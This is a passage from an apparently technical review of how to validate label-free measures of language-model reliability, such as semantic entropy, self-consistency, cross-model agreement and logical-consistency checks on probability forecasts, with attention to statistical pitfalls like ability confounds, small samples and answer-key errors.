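*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked models the same questions in eight languages and measured how much each answer depended on the model's written reasoning. On knowledge questions, models relied less on their reasoning in the languages where they were more confident, with a correlation of −0.97 across languages. Within a single language, the correlation between confidence and reliance averaged −0.01. The study measured reliance on reasoning, not accuracy, but a validation study could also find a strong correlation across languages that nearly disappears within each one.

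BLEU, a standard automatic metric for machine translation, scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 across systems translating into English, but below 0.5 across individual segments of text. Averaging over many segments removes much of the noise in both the metric and the ratings, so a metric can be good at comparing systems but unreliable for a single segment.

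Ding calculates each correlation, from 0.20 to 0.59, across questions within one model and benchmark. These correlations don't imply that more consistent models are more accurate, and GPT-4.1 is a counterexample. When Paleka and colleagues compare consistency with Brier scores, each data point is a whole forecaster, so we couldn't use a high correlation to decide which of a forecaster's predictions to believe.

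### Other reasons for a correlation between models

When consistency and accuracy rise together across models, general ability may explain both. A more capable model knows more, makes fewer calculation errors and follows formatting instructions more reliably. It will usually be both more accurate and more consistent, even if measuring its consistency adds nothing to what we could have guessed about its accuracy from its size. If ability has a correlation of 0.9 with both consistency and accuracy, those two will have a correlation of 0.81 with each other even if nothing else connects them.

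This is harmless if we only want to tell strong models from weak ones. But when we compare two models of similar ability, or change a model to make it more consistent, we cannot assume that the more consistent model is also more capable.

Researchers can remove the effect of model ability statistically. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a study of whether similar models fail together, uses partial correlations, which measure the association that remains after allowing for ability. A simpler check is to measure the correlation separately within groups of models of similar ability.

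In *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025) had 24 models judge pairs of answers written by other models, and measured how consistently each judge preferred the same one of two competing models. They compared this consistency with the judge's own Elo score, a rating based on people's votes between models. The correlation was 0.91 across all 24 judges, but 0.74, 0.76 and 0.12 within the low-, middle- and high-performing groups.

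We would expect these lower correlations if ability explained much of the overall result, but they don't prove that it did. Correlations also fall across a narrower range of models, because the metric's errors stay the same size while the differences between models shrink. Predicting a judge's Elo score from its consistency gave an average error of 35 points. That is small compared with the 307 points between the strongest and weakest judges, but the top five spanned only 44 points. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that their metric can't distinguish between the best models.

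A high correlation is easier to get when the models differ widely in ability. *CoEval* (2026) ranks thirteen models without labels and gets a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with their accuracy. But the models range from GPT-4o to a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, and almost any sensible test would put those two in the right order. Someone who wants to use a metric to choose between leading models needs to validate it on leading models.

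With only three models, a metric unrelated to accuracy has a one in six chance of ranking them in exactly the right order. If a researcher tries five independent metrics of this kind, the chance that at least one gets the order right is about 60%. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) shows how unstable correlations can be in small samples. Among German-to-English translation systems, BLEU had a correlation of −1 with human ratings across the top four systems and 1 across those ranked second to fifth, even though the two groups share three systems.

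Five of the 24 judges that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested are versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. They probably share many strengths and weaknesses, so they count as fewer than five independent data points. Even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. Ding found 15 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The models chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected from each model's general preference for certain options.

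Large samples of answers have the same weakness. Ding's 265,000 samples cover only 394 questions, and a student who wrote a poor prompt used it on many of them. The audit therefore calculates its margins of error by resampling whole students, then checks the results by resampling whole questions. All twelve correlations between C and correctness stay positive with both methods.

A few weak systems can create or hide a correlation between a metric and human ratings. Mathur and colleagues found that one translation metric had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 systems translating from English to German. Without two outliers, the correlation was −0.01. For translation from Gujarati to English, removing one outlier raised the same metric's correlation from −0.57 to 0.82. A researcher who chooses which systems to exclude after seeing the results could therefore get very different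 correlations. Mathur and colleagues identify outliers from the human ratings alone and report results both with and without them.

Missing answers can have a similar effect. Ding compared C with the confidence that GPT-4.1 mini states in words, and stated confidence seemed better for deciding which answers to withhold. But the software could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 GPQA questions, and these were easier than average, so the comparison was biased against C.

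**Errors in the labels.** If a model gives the right answer in every sample but the answer key is wrong, the study will record a self-consistent error. Ding suspects this happened on a minority of GPQA questions. On one of them, the key lists B, but GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models answered D. Such mistakes can't explain an error rate of 48% unless the key is very bad, but they matter far more when errors are rare. If 3% of the keys in the finance study were wrong, they could account for about half of its 5.8% error rate among consistent answers, although its exam questions have professionally checked keys.

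In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) checked the answer key for errors before scoring two models on 100 trivia questions. Agreement between an answer and three further samples had an AUROC of 0.765 for one model and 0.790 for the other. The models made only nine and eight mistakes, so one wrong label could have changed either AUROC by up to about 0.1.

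Human ratings are also noisy, because another group of raters might have given different scores. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that this noise prevents even an ideal metric from matching the ratings perfectly. A modest correlation may therefore be due to noisy ratings, a poor metric, or both.

### Turning a score into a probability

If a score ranks answers well but is badly calibrated, researchers can use labels to correct it. They measure how often answers with a given score were right and report that share instead of the score. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a C of 0.8 or more would be reported as a probability of about 52%.

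*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Truth Anchoring. It trains a small neural network on answers labelled right or wrong to predict each label from the answer's score alone. The main part of the training penalty is a proper scoring rule, which by itself would lead the network towards the true probability that an answer with a given score is right. A second part, with equal weight by default, penalises the network for ranking wrong answers above right ones.

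The network can't add information that the score doesn't contain. Srey and colleagues prove a limit on how well any score can rank answers:

|AUROC − ½| ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p)))

Here p is the share of answers that are right, and I is the mutual information between score and correctness, which measures how much knowing the score reduces our uncertainty about whether the answer is right. If half the answers are right, a perfect score has an I of about 0.69. With an I of 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.2, so AUROC can't be above 0.7.

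They tested the method on ten scores, including semantic entropy and others based on word probabilities or the model's internal activations. For the model Ministral-3-8B, average ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.10 on TriviaQA (general knowledge questions), from 0.33 to 0.06 on SciQ (science questions), and from 0.35 to 0.14 on PopQA (questions about obscure people and things). Average AUROC rose by only 0.03 to 0.05.

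AUROC changes little because a network that turns higher scores into higher probabilities doesn't change the order of the answers. For many of the scores, AUROC didn't change at all. The largest gains came from scores that tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. On SciQ, a score based on internal activations had an AUROC of 0.349 before the correction and 0.651 after it, exactly what reversing the order would give. Semantic entropy also did slightly worse than guessing on SciQ, at 0.456, and rose to 0.670. Without labels, a researcher would have used these scores uncorrected and trusted wrong answers more than right ones.

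Srey and colleagues also trained the network with few labels, or with some labels deliberately corrupted. Their reported changes imply these averages on SciQ:

| Labels used for training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (original scores) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| 128 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| All, with 50% corrupted | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Training with eight labels cut the ECE by more than half, but training with so few can worsen ranking. On TriviaQA, it reduced the average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.63, presumably because the network learned accidental patterns in such a small sample.

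A large fall in ECE can come from correcting the average level of confidence, without any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With half the labels corrupted, the network ranked answers no better than chance, yet its ECE was only a third of the original. We would expect this if it had learned to give nearly every answer a probability close to 50%, which is a reasonable estimate when roughly half the answers are right. With 30% of the labels corrupted, the network did learn something useful, raising AUROC on SciQ by about 0.04 over the original scores.

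The method can work with few or imperfect labels, as long as they are right more often than wrong and come from similar questions. A correction learned on one dataset worked less well on others. Srey and colleagues tested the method mainly on short factual questions, with models of three to nine billion parameters. They advise against using it for open-ended tasks, where it could make a subjective answer look like a fact that is probably true. If people disagree about what counts as a right answer, they will also disagree about the labels, and the network's output will depend on whose labels it learned from.

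## Agreement between repeated answers

Researchers can measure how well a model's answers to a question agree by counting how many match, by grouping them by meaning, or by rewording the question to see whether the answer changes. Each method catches some errors but misses any that the model repeats every time.

### Majority voting

A language model writes an answer one word at a time, computing a probability for each possible next word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, so the model gives the same answer every time. Sampling instead picks words at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. The model then reasons differently on each attempt and may reach a different answer.

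Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting over such samples in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2023). The researcher samples many solutions, discards the reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. Zhang and colleagues summarise the premise: a complex problem has several routes to its one right answer, while errors diverge. (Some researchers also reward models in training for giving the majority answer.)

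The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even without a majority. Suppose 40% of samples are right and the other 60% are spread evenly over twenty wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about 3% of the votes, so the right answer wins easily. But if 45% of samples give the same wrong answer, that answer will usually win, and drawing more samples makes this more certain.

Voting is easy when the answers are numbers or option letters, which software can compare directly. It is harder when they are sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words.

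### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, solves this problem by grouping answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. They had another language model, GPT-3.5, judge this.
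3. Find the share of answers in each group, pᵢ, and compute the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

For example, suppose we ask a model ten times what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Seven answers say in various words that it targets KRAS G12C, which is right, two say KRAS G12D, and one says EGFR. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all meant different things. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded versions of the right answer would also score 2.30. If the three wrong answers in this example all differed from one another, the self-consistency score C would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94 because it also depends on how much the minority answers differ.

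Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from 2023 and five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping. The grouping sometimes failed. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

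Farquhar et al. (2024) use semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. They also suggest that confabulations were a principal category of error at the time, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that can also detect other kinds of error.

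### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the errors that semantic entropy misses. They asked models general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ, and collected one greedy answer and 15 random samples for each question. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. If any sample differed, they called the error inconsistent.

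They counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a greater share of larger models' errors. If a small model makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 10 of each, the larger model is more accurate, but checking for agreement would miss half of its errors instead of a quarter.

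Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from right answers. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and the same two sets of questions. These are the lowest and highest AUROCs across the eight combinations:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 | No |
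| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 | No |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 | No |
| Probe of the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 | Yes |
| The same probe combined with a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 | Yes |

A probe is a small neural network trained on labelled answers to recognise errors. The probes here were trained on the same dataset that supplied the test questions. When Tan and colleagues trained single-model probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, AUROC on self-consistent errors was between 0.69 and 0.79.

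Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on self-consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their unanimity. Their entropy is therefore zero or close to it, and no right answer can have an entropy below zero. At best, right answers tie with wrong ones, and ties count as half. If every self-consistent error has zero entropy and 90% of right answers do too, AUROC is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. (Two of the eight scores are slightly above 0.5, presumably because the entropy calculation used a different set of samples.)

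The other methods give more independent evidence. Asking a model whether its answer is true doesn't measure agreement between samples, but it also worked less well on self-consistent errors in all eight combinations. Even the probes, which used labels and the model's activations, were worse at detecting these errors than other errors.

Another way to avoid the circularity is to choose questions by subject. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 on four models of at most seven billion parameters, two of them versions of GPT-2. Probes trained on labelled answers reached 0.80 to 0.94 on the same models. But probes trained only on TruthfulQA performed close to chance on other datasets, so they can't easily replace semantic entropy where labels are missing.

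More capable models don't always make agreement less useful. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, compared six consistency metrics on each of three models, using five samples per question. The best AUROCs were:

| Questions | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| PopQA (people and things, including obscure ones) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
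| SelfAware (questions with no answer) | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On TriviaQA, agreement was much less informative for the two stronger models, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding about model size. On PopQA, it was more informative for the stronger models. Perhaps they had learned well-known trivia, including well-known mistakes, but still had to guess about obscure people, so their answers varied. Chauhan reports that models confidently repeat the same made-up answer to questions that have no answer, which would explain why agreement was no better than chance for GPT-4o and Gemini.

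### Rewording the question

Repeating an identical question can't reveal errors that depend on its wording or layout. A model that always picks the second option will give the same answer in every sample, but its answer will change if the researcher reorders the options.

Zhang and colleagues tested this approach in October 2026, in the finance study discussed in the previous section. They took 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of an exam for investment analysts, an exam on market charts, and FinQA, which requires calculations from financial tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering or relabelling the options, paraphrasing the question, translating it into Spanish, French or German, adding irrelevant text, or negating it so that a different answer became right. One model wrote three versions for each kind of change, and another checked them. GPT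 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 then answered the original and altered questions.

This produced 23,170 observations, each covering one question, one kind of change and one experimental set-up:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Consistency below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

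Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. Filtering out the inconsistent answers cuts the error rate among the rest by a third but leaves 60% of the errors.

Both facts hold because 89.7% of all observations pass the filter, and a group that large contains most of the errors even at a lower error rate. The share of errors that pass is the share of observations that pass, multiplied by the ratio of the error rate after filtering to the rate before: 0.897 × 5.8/8.7 = 0.60. Discarding 2,378 observations at random would have left the error rate at 8.7% and let 89.7% of the errors pass. The consistency filter removed 801 errors, while a perfect filter could have removed all 2,014 by discarding the same number of observations. Right answers passed 92.5% of the time and wrong answers 60.2%, so the AUROC of this cutoff is only 0.66.

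The share of errors that passed varied between question sets, from 48% on the easier analyst exam to 83% on FinQA, even though FinQA has no answer options and so allows many more wrong answers. FinQA's share may be higher because a model that misunderstands which figures to use can make the same mistake however the researcher words the question. Any errors in FinQA's answer key would also raise the share.

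Zhang and colleagues emphasise that 77.7% of the consistent errors were identical in all versions of the question, and they take this as evidence of a stable preference for the wrong answer. The errors are real and stable under rewording, but the percentage follows largely from the scoring and mainly reflects how many of them were multiple-choice. Four multiple-choice answers can reach a consistency of 0.8 only if all four agree, and 942 of the 1,213 consistent errors, also 77.7%, came from the three multiple-choice exams.

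The effective sample is also smaller than 23,170, because those observations come from 800 questions, or about 29 per question. One wrong fact that a model has learned can produce several consistent errors in the table, so the study's very small p-values overstate the certainty of its results.

Researchers can also test whether a model applies the same concept consistently across related prompts. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) does this by comparing what models generate with how they evaluate it. A consistent model will also apply its mistaken concepts consistently. In the paper's medical case study, more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had validated, even after allowing for their benchmark scores.

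### Asking other models

If a model repeats its own mistakes, we could ask a different model. This helps if the two models make different mistakes, but the two main studies seem to disagree about whether they do.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They conclude that such errors rarely overlap. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items that both had answered. If the models' errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 45 items. Both made consistent errors on 159 items, 3.5 times as many. This ratio understates the overlap, because the expected 45 includes shared errors of any kind. Counting all errors, the models shared 282, 6.3 times the expected number.

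One study reports a share of errors and the other a ratio to chance, so the numbers are hard to compare. If GPT 5.5 and Claude had equal error rates, each would have made about 440 errors on these items, about 64% of which would be the 282 shared errors. The 9.6% overlap may still be more than chance. If Llama made self-consistent errors on 5% of all questions, for example, the overlap expected by chance would be at most 5%.

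The overlap probably differs between the two pairs. Llama3.1-70B is five times the size of Qwen2.5-14B, so it may have correctly answered many of the questions that Qwen got wrong. Tan and colleagues also counted an overlap only if both models gave the same wrong answer to an open question, whereas the 282 shared errors include questions where the two models gave different wrong answers.

More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Such agreement was higher between models from the same company, but even after controlling for company, it rose with the accuracy of both models.

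Shared errors limit how accurate a vote between models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of fifteen models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A second model can expose errors even if it doesn't improve the vote, because two models that give conflicting answers can't both be right. In the finance study, if the error rates were equal, Claude would have been right on about a third of the items that GPT 5.5 got wrong, and their disagreement would have flagged all of them. The remaining errors include every case where both models gave the same wrong answer.

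The second model's ability seems to matter more than whether it comes from a different family. Tan and colleagues tried several models as checkers for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ. The original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe of Llama3.1-70B raised this to 0.879, and adding one of Qwen2.5-72B raised it to 0.869. With three-billion-parameter models, the scores were 0.845 for Llama and 0.836 for Qwen. Using a different family helped a little at each size, but using a larger model helped more.

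### Hard questions or shared biases

Two models can be wrong on many of the same questions without sharing any misconception, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model is wrong on 2% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and a fifth of the questions are hard. Each model then has an error rate of 9.6%. If we ignored difficulty and treated their errors as independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 0.096² = 0.92% of questions. But if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 3.2% of questions, 3.5 times as many.

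Difficulty alone could therefore produce the ratio that Zhang and colleagues report. If the questions are divided more sharply, with error rates of 80% on a tenth of them and 2% on the rest, the ratio is 6.7, which is higher than even the like-for-like figure. The errors could also be self-consistent, since each model may have learned its own mistake about an obscure subject.

When models err only because a question is hard, they should often reach different wrong answers, and a researcher will see them disagree. But models that share a bias will agree on the same wrong answer, and a researcher who treats agreement as evidence can't detect the error from their outputs.

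Correlations between forecasting errors are especially hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. But two forecasters who both give unpredictable events a probability of about 50% will both be about 50 points too low when an event happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors will be almost perfectly correlated even if neither is biased.

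Comparing the wrong answers gives a better test. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so differences in difficulty alone can't explain why the models chose the same option. However, an unusually plausible wrong option could attract otherwise dissimilar models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* allows for this by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attract other models. The 38 models it tested still shared more wrong answers than this baseline predicts, although the baseline uses each model's overall error rate and so doesn't remove the effect of difficulty.

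The excess was about twice as large for the model pairs with the most similar writing as for those with the least similar (0.167 against 0.086, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum). The study measured similarity by how well a compression program could use patterns shared by both models' texts. Hard questions can't easily explain the difference, because every pair answered the same questions. The difference suggests that similar models share some errors because of how they work, though the association was modest after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning.

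In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Errors in these estimates have a direction and a size, so averaging the answers should cancel random errors. Fifteen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question and the random variation around it.

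The random parts were almost perfectly independent, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But for a typical model, 91% of the variation in error came from its average error on each question, which repeated sampling can't remove. They express this as an effective number of independent answers,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of answers and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two answers to the same question, measured across all questions. With ρ = 0.906, thirty answers from one model are worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1 independent answers. Thirty answers from different models, with ρ = 0.591, are worth 1.65.

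Averaging thirty answers from the same model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Mixing answers from five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's answers separately, but none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than averaging answers from the best model alone.

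Different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, so averaging worked much less well than it would have if hard questions had only made the estimates more scattered. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their answers towards about a million. This shared bias explains about 17% of the variation in a typical model's average errors. The rest could come from similar training text, the way the questions were written, or mistakes in the answer key. Key errors are probably a small part, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

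They also let the models see one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error its members shared on each question hardly changed. Researchers who use agreement as evidence should therefore measure it before the models see one another's answers.

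## Logical consistency between probability forecasts

Asking a model about a related event can sometimes reveal a mistake that repeating the question would miss because the model makes it every time. For example, if a model always gives a 60% chance that there will be a fusion plant before 2040 and a 55% chance that there won't, its answers are stable but conflict, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

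### Building the checks

Paleka and colleagues automated this kind of test in December 2024. Their software takes a forecasting question, generates others with a known logical relation to it, asks the forecaster for a probability on each one separately, and measures how badly the answers break the rule for that relation. If F(P) is the forecaster's probability that a statement P will turn out true, three of their ten rules are:

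- **Negation:** F(P) + F(¬P) = 1. The probabilities that something will happen and that it won't must add up to 1.
- **Conditional:** F(P) × F(Q | P) = F(P ∧ Q). The probability of two events together must equal the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first.
- **Expected evidence:** F(P) = F(P | Q) × F(Q) + F(P | ¬Q) × (1 − F(Q)). A forecast must equal the average of what it would be if Q were true and if Q were false, weighted by the probability of each. If the model would say 0.8 after a successful reactor test and 0.4 after a failed one, and gives success a probability of 0.5, it should say 0.6 now.

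The other seven rules cover rewordings, implications, chains of conditional events, and statements joined by "and" or "or".

They took 242 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles. Articles mostly report things that happened, so a question written from one tends to have the answer "yes". They reduced this bias by having a language model replace the people, places or companies in the questions with others. An AI search service then looked up the outcomes, with an error rate below 5% in their tests.

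Badly written questions can invalidate a consistency check. If a supposed negation has a slightly different deadline, a consistent forecaster will seem to break the rule, so a language model rejected sets of questions that didn't have the intended structure. Random pairs of questions also produce absurd conditional questions, such as one about SpaceX's valuation given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. A model therefore scored 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the top 200 for each rule were kept.

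It matters that the forecaster answers each question separately, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 0.6 can get 0.4 for the negation by subtraction, without knowing anything more about the event. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on 30 sets of related forecasting questions. With each question in a new chat, the models broke the rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. With all the related questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 broke a rule in only one of the 30 sets.

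### Turning a violation into a number

Real forecasts are almost never exactly consistent. A difference between 48% on one run and 50% on the next is no reason to discard a model, so researchers need to measure the size of violations as well as detect them.

Paleka and colleagues measure the size of an inconsistency with a modified Dutch book. If prices were fixed, a trader could make unlimited profit from inconsistent forecasts by repeating the same winning bets, so the paper treats the forecasts as opening prices in a market that adjusts to each trade. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if the statement turns out true, and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it turns out false. The arbitrage metric V is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee.

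Suppose the forecaster gives 0.6 to both P and its negation. The trader's best move is to bring both prices down to 0.5. If P happens, she loses ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 on P and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the negation, for a profit of 0.041. If P doesn't happen, the two amounts swap and the profit is the same. For any pair of forecasts, the negation formula is

V = −2 ln( √[F(P)(1 − F(¬P))] + √[(1 − F(P))F(¬P)] ).

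For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, this gives −2 ln(√0.20 + √0.30) = 0.010. For 0.6 and 0.6, it gives −2 ln(√0.24 + √0.24) = 0.041, so doubling the excess probability from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the score. Paleka and colleagues use 0.01 as the threshold for a failed check under every rule.

The metric penalises the same gap more heavily near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90, which is 0.1 away from 1, as is the sum of 0.5 and 0.6, but they receive a higher penalty of 0.057. This weighting is deliberate, because the difference between 1% and 11% usually matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%. Using profit as a common unit also lets the researchers average scores from different rules.

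The second metric, called frequentist, uses a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the world n times and reports the share of simulations in which each event occurs. Its forecasts would vary by chance, so the metric measures how many standard deviations the real forecasts are from its average forecasts, scaled so that n doesn't matter. The threshold again corresponds to forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6.

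### Comparing consistency with Brier scores

Paleka and colleagues built forecasters on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's early reasoning models, and prompted them with and without step-by-step reasoning. The forecasters were often inconsistent. One of the reasoning models, o1-mini, failed the negation check on 58% of the question pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news articles.

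The table gives correlations between violation scores and Brier scores across forecasters. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Forecasting sites, arbitrage | Forecasting sites, frequentist | News, arbitrage | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
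| Chain of two conditionals | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The conditional check did well on both sets of questions, while the negation check went from a fairly strong positive correlation to a negative one. These correlations are imprecise because eight models with two kinds of prompt give at most about sixteen forecasters. With fourteen independent forecasters, the 95% interval around 0.60 would run from about 0.10 to 0.86, and the one around −0.36 from −0.75 to 0.21. The real uncertainty is greater because several forecasters share a model. Consistency under negation therefore wasn't a dependable good sign on news questions, but we can't conclude that it is a bad one.

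The conditional check's correlation of 0.92 is the highest of ten, so chance probably inflated it. Even with only fourteen forecasters, though, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.76. The correlation also stayed high on the second set of questions, but the same forecasters answered both sets, so this doesn't show that the check would work for other models.

Some rules may track accuracy better than others because a forecaster can't satisfy them by assigning 50% to everything. Such a forecaster breaks only three of the ten rules: the two conditional rules in the table, and a rule that splits "P or Q" into "P" and "Q but not P". On the news questions, these three have the highest correlations under the arbitrage metric. A model with little relevant knowledge can satisfy the negation rule by staying close to 50%, which would weaken that rule's link with accuracy. To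 satisfy the conditional rules, it has to give different probabilities to different events. Paleka and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of rule. For the expected evidence rule on questions from forecasting sites, the correlation is 0.20 with the arbitrage metric and 0.77 with the other metric for the same forecasts. The arbitrage metric may do worse here because a few forecasts near 0 or 1 can dominate its average. A researcher without labels could not tell which metric to prefer.

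### How much of this is general ability?

Paleka and colleagues say that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, they correlated each model's error rate on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, with its Brier scores. The correlation was 0.55 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated more strongly with Brier scores, at 0.62 to 0.85 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 to 0.66 on the news questions.

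This suggests that consistency is a better indicator of forecasting performance than an exam score is, but it doesn't show how much of the correlation would remain after controlling for ability. That depends on how strongly consistency correlates with MMLU, which the paper doesn't report. If that correlation were 0.7, for example, controlling for MMLU would reduce the combined arbitrage score's correlation with the Brier score on forecasting-site questions from 0.62 to 0.39, and the conditional check's from 0.92 to 0.90. MMLU is also a rough measure of ability, so some of the remaining correlation could still be due to ability. The Brier score is an imperfect measure of forecasting skill too, since a strong model with an early training cutoff may do worse than a weaker but better-informed one.

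They also left out every forecaster with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. This makes the test stricter, because including very weak models would have made a high correlation easier to get. But it means the result applies only to forecasters already known to do better than always saying 50%, and researchers need labels to know which ones do.

### A later test with fifteen models

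The closest replication uses newer models and a much narrower subject. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed fifteen models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked where the next day's return would fall. They divided returns into four bands and asked about all 14 events that can be made from those bands, each in a separate session, for 100 stock-date pairs.

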